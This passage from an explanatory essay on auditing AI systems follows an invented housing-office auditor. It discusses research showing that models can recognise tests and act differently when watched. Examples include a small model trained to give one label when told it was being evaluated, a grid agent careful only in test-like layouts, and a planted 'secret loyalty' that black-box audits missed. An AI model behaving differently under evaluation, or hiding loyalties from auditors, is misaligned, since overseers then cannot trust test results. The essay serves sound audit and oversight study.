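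A zero-knowledge proof would go further. This cryptographic technique lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The office could in principle prove that its decisions on real applications met an agreed limit on group differences, without showing anyone the model or the files. Researchers have built such proofs for the training of simple models and for decisions made during use. The proofs need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing power, according to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues. Current regulation doesn't provide for them, according to Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues. A proof also covers only the statement it was written for, so the office could prove that two groups clear the cut-off at equal rates even if the software still ranked both by shelter costs.

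### The argument that tests cannot identify a disposition

A language model may treat tests differently even if the provider is honest. A model with evaluation awareness can tell, to some degree, that it is being tested, and its behaviour may change as a result. In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argued in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that a finite set of behavioural tests therefore can't single out the disposition behind a model's behaviour. By disposition he means whatever determines how the model would act in every possible situation. His argument has three premises:

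1. **Testing is finite.** The evaluator sees what the model does in a limited set of situations.
2. **Behaviour can depend on clues.** Some feature of a situation may indicate whether it is a test, and the model may act differently depending on that feature.
3. **More than one disposition fits.** There are at least two dispositions that produce the same behaviour in every tested situation and different behaviour elsewhere.

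If all this is true, either disposition would give the evaluator the same data with the same probability:

P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible set of test results D

Here θ and θ′ are the two dispositions. No analysis of the data D can tell them apart, because nothing in D depends on which one the model has.

The conclusion does not need the premise about clues. It follows from finite testing and the existence of two matching dispositions. The premise about clues explains why more testing may not help. In a companion paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that a larger and more varied set of tests will find more faults, but that if the new tests still differ recognisably from real use, the remaining faults may be the ones that appear only outside testing.

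Tests cover a finite number of situations, so two AI systems can behave alike in testing and differently in use. To show this, Santos-Grueiro simulated agents that had to cross a grid without falling into lava. One agent was careful everywhere, and the other only in layouts that looked like the test. In the test, the careful agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the other in 0.008%, a difference that could easily be chance. In conditions meant to resemble real use, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48%.

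Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they didn't. It did this perfectly with the wording used in training, but when he reworded the instructions, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time, mostly because it stopped producing valid labels. These demonstrations show that someone can build such a system, though a crude one may break when the wording changes. They are not evidence that any model in use behaves this way, and he doesn't claim they are.

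He states that the result is conditional, not a universal impossibility. An evaluator who has other grounds for expecting a model to behave consistently, such as knowledge of how the developer trained it, can draw stronger conclusions than the tests alone allow. An auditor can still learn from the tests how often the system fails under the conditions she tried.

### How recognisable are the tests?

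The practical importance of the premise about clues depends on how well models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this by showing 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asking each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

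The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. Companies have since released newer models, which will recognise tests more often if the trend holds.

Using a fixed set of questions, instead of questions chosen for each model, lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which model wrote the real-use transcripts, since every model tested rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The researchers measured what models can do when asked directly and did not test whether they consider the question unprompted.

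The housing auditor can use the same method, because the software is open. With the office's permission, she mixes 50 of her invented applications with 50 real ones, removes the names, and asks the language model which are tests. If it scores 0.9, she should rewrite hers, perhaps adding a few crossed-out dates and some irrelevant detail, such as a paragraph about a landlord's dog.

Making the tests more realistic does help, though small clues leave a lot of room. Santos-Grueiro derived a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

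V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any action. I measures how much the clues reveal about whether the model is in a test, from 0 (nothing) to about 0.69 (everything). If I is 0, the model behaves the same in both settings. But if I is 0.02, about 3% of the maximum, V can be as high as 0.2, so a model that did something harmful in 1% of tests could do it in up to 21% of real cases.

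### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, who adjusted models' internal signals connected with being tested. The models' safety-related behaviour changed, but by different amounts and in different directions. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Nayan and colleagues' finding that the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to act on it vary independently.

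The change can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because nothing it does there has real consequences.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Counting such mentions gives only a minimum estimate of how often a model recognises a test, since it may not mention every test it recognises.

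### Monitoring and unannounced tests

If the auditor studies decisions on real applications, the model has no test to recognise. She could draw 500 applications from the office's logs and have caseworkers judge them without seeing the model's scores. If the model makes errors about as often on these applications as in her tests, she has good evidence that testing didn't change its behaviour in the situations the sample covered.

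But she can't choose which cases the logs contain. Real applications don't arrive in matched pairs, and a combination that occurs five times a year may not appear among 500 files. The logs are also finite, so Santos-Grueiro's argument applies to them too. They contain nothing about conditions that first arise next year. Where one error could kill someone, it isn't acceptable to wait for that error to appear in the logs.

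In an unannounced test, the auditor chooses the cases and submits them through the same web form that applicants use, at ordinary times and from ordinary internet connections. Someone has to remove the fake applications before staff act on them. If the office does this, it knows which ones are fake, so the auditor could instead give the list to a city inspector, who withdraws each application after the software has scored it and before staff open it. This protects the test against a dishonest provider and removes some of the clues that a model might pick up from an official test environment, although the text of the applications may still look invented.

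If announced and unannounced tests give different results, the auditor can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. She first sends identical applications through her login and through the public form. If their scores differ, the difference comes from the route, and she should ask the office why. She then uses the public form to send tidy, obviously artificial applications and realistic ones with the same facts. If only the artificial ones get equal treatment, the software is reacting to the text. The cause could be evaluation awareness or trouble with untidy writing. Real applicants get the worse treatment in both cases, and she can't tell from the scores which it is.

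### How much access is enough?

Those who think auditors need to see inside the model and those who prefer to test it from outside agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which only allows testing from outside, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that don't resemble their guesses. They also can't separately test parts of a system, such as a filter that blocks certain answers. And a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

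Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the necessary minimum and often gives the clearest evidence. An auditor can use the same test on systems built in different ways, repeat it cheaply, and run it before anyone uses the system on people, all without seeing a company's trade secrets. But they say it isn't sufficient in every context. It can't show what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, and it may not provide the evidence a court needs. Both papers therefore reject audits based on documents alone, but neither claims that black-box tests can answer every question.

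Researchers disagree about how much more access auditors should get. Casper and colleagues want them to have white-box and outside-the-box access wherever the public needs a high level of scrutiny. They suggest that auditors could run whatever analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights, which would address some of the companies' worries about leaks. Cen and Alur would add access only when a particular question requires it, and think that access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. Companies have an interest in this dispute. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

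Unless the auditor knows which system produced her results, black-box evidence lacks the certainty that Cen and Alur value. In the paired test through the special login, she could be certain that something at the office had treated her 300 pairs equally, but not that it was the software that ranks families.

More access would help the housing auditor with each of the problems in a different way.

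| What she suspects | What she could do with white-box access | What she could do with outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|
| A rare fault | Use the model's gradients to search for inputs that change the result sharply | Read the developer's own error reports, and test those cases |
| Special treatment of auditors | Run the model herself and compare its answers with real letters | Check the logs to see which version answered her |
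| Evaluation awareness | Look for an internal signal that separates tests from real use | Compare scores in her tests with scores in the logs |

White-box access also has limits. A provider could hand over a different model from the one it uses, so the auditor would still have to compare the supplied model's answers with real decisions. An internal signal that separates tests from real use may not affect behaviour. In the exercise where an AI agent searched models for planted behaviours, white-box tools helped only modestly.

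Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, may be more useful for finding some faults than a view of the model's internals. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits mostly missed a loyalty planted in a model, but checks of its training data could find it.

The housing auditor may have no realistic chance of getting the language model's weights, which belong to a company that has no contract with her or the office. A more modest request is for the office's logs. She can pick 200 past applications at random after the software has scored them, ask for their recorded scores, and compare these with letters that the applicants still have. The office didn't know during scoring which files she would pick, so it would have to alter old records to mislead her.

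## Independence, the report and what follows

Some of the housing auditor's results would embarrass the office that hired her, and the office's influence can weaken the audit without anyone falsifying a result. If the office pays her, she may soften her findings to get next year's contract. If it can choose its auditor, it can replace her with someone more lenient. It can also cut her time with the system, or strike out figures as confidential before the council reads them.

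Outside evaluators often have too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before releasing it. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, evaluations often need 20 business days or more.

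Evaluators who take no money can still depend on a company's goodwill. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, although they stood by their findings.

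### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors are affected by the way they are chosen and paid comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which for most of them was less than proper measurements would have cost.

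Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system with four parts:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor chosen at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
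3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning.
4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also made fewer false reports under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by the new system having attracted more honest people.

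The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than most findings about AI.

The city council could copy much of this for the housing audit. It could draw the auditor's name from a list of qualified people, pay her a fixed fee, and have a second tester resubmit a fifth of her applications to the same version of the software. The second tester could catch invented or careless figures, but wouldn't notice if the auditor had chosen the wrong claims to test.

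### Should auditors compete for clients?

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a similar fund for AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would select and pay the assessors.

Others want to keep a market. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, wants governments to set safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify them. A developer they certified would get some protection from liability. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have made a similar proposal, in which the private body could also impose penalties. Freedman argues that verifiers would keep factual questions separate from political ones. Competition is supposed to make them better at measuring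 safety, and a verifier that failed to secure the government's outcomes could lose its licence.

Scholl replies in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that finance has already tried this. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a competitor more willing to give that rating. The agencies also had government certification. But refusing top ratings would have lost them customers immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete on speed and cost for the same reason.

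Scholl notes that assigning verifiers at random would stop developers shopping around, but thinks it would also remove the competition that is meant to drive innovation. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this objection is too strong, because auditors there had a financial reason to measure well even though plants couldn't choose them. But paying for accuracy requires a trustworthy second measurement, and nobody has one yet for questions such as whether a model would deceive its developer.

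Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. A more modest Californian bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from 2027 and let people report enrolled auditors' misconduct to it.

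### How much confidence an audit supports

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Their cost estimates for these levels are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What a clean result supports | What could still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
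| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests of several versions, some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
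| 3. High | Years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | The company has no major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company complied, even if it had tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

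The independence requirements also become stricter at each level. At level 1, auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

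The housing auditor can make the same kind of statement, even though she isn't auditing a frontier developer. Her work most resembles level 2, because she repeated tests, read logs and questioned staff over several months. She should state in her report that her audit could have missed a determined attempt to deceive her.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company withholds information without adequate justification. In the housing case, the auditor could reasonably apply this by refusing to certify the claim.

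### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 29 September, executives of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord doesn't specify how, and over the next two months people argued about money, access and publication.

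Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, a condition Accenture appears to fail.

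Publication was more contentious. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

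Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The terms of three of the arrangements differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto a report, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
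| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with staff interviews subject to OpenAI's rules | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can't freely publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

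The METR terms apply to only some of Anthropic's evaluators. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), those on the lowest of three tiers, such as SecureBio, still need the company's approval before publishing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish information from interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction could matter a great deal if, for example, an employee says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

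Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

Critics argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot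 with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

Better contracts may not be enough to make evaluators independent. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators share funders and former colleagues with the companies. He adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the AEF-1 standard can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Even an evaluator with full editorial control may still worry that a company won't let it do another evaluation after a harsh report. The Gujarat system removed that worry by no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered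 to give up choosing its evaluators.

### Writing a finding

The housing auditor has editorial control, so any exaggeration in her report is her own fault. Her first draft includes this conclusion about the override test:

> Caseworkers rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, so human oversight at the housing office is a sham.

She can't support this sentence. Staff corrected some of the errors she planted, and other caseworkers in the office spotted most of them without seeing the scores, so carelessness is a poor explanation. The sentence also gives no date or version, and the office could dismiss the whole finding by producing one caseworker who had corrected a score.

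Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated claims. The auditor's register already contains a suitable claim, so she rewrites the finding around it, with these invented details:

- **Claim:** Staff can override the ranking. The claim fails if they correct fewer than 80% of planted errors.
- **Evidence:** Staff corrected 21 of 60 applications with false low scores, or 35%. The software later undid four of those corrections. The claim fails.
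- **Version and date:** Scoring model 3.2, with the language model and prompt in use from 11 May to 19 June 2026.
- **Uncertainty:** The 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 48%. Staff knew that the office would run tests, so they may normally correct fewer errors.
- **Not tested:** Applications that staff never open, and scores that are too high.
- **The office's response:** The office accepts the figures. It plans to hide each score until the caseworker has recorded her own judgement. The auditor has not tested this change.

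The summary has no room for the list, so she could write, "In May and June 2026, staff corrected 21 of 60 planted errors, well short of the 80% required." This is less dramatic than the first draft, but the office will find it much harder to dispute.

Before publishing, she sends the office a draft and gives it two weeks to correct mistakes or supply evidence. An opinion article in the Financial Express argues that a company may challenge errors and identify information that would be dangerous to release. It adds that a dispute over wording shouldn't keep a finding out of the report, and that the report should record any material disagreement. She keeps a log of every change the office requested and whether she accepted it.

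She may need to give the council the full report and publish a version without details that could identify a family. Both versions should state when the findings expire. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, so hers would expire if the scoring model or prompt changed.

### What publication changed: Gender Shades

A published audit can lead a company to fix its product even if no law requires it. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They tested it on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, depending on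 the company.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
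| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and each now did better than Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. This suggests that naming the companies helped, but it doesn't prove it, because they weren't chosen at random and Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results for comparison. The named companies also knew which photographs the first audit had used, so they could have improved on that set more than on other faces.

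Many audits achieve less. Birhane, Steed and colleagues reviewed AI audits and found that only a subset of the studies had led to the accountability their authors wanted. In each success described so far, the audit gave someone a reason to act. In Gujarat, the regulator could punish the dirtiest plants. The maker of the health-care algorithm could confirm the bias on its own data. *Gender Shades* named competing companies and gave a figure for each that anyone could compare. New York's hiring audits were public too, but for two years the city barely checked them. These are only a few cases, and people are more likely to hear about audits that succeeded.

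They still suggest what the housing auditor should do with her report. She addresses it to the city council, which can withhold payment from the developer under its contract, and names the person responsible for each repair. For instance, the developer can fix the software within weeks so that it doesn't undo caseworkers' corrections overnight. She also sets a date to repeat the override test and writes 60 new applications with false scores for it, because the office has seen the old ones.
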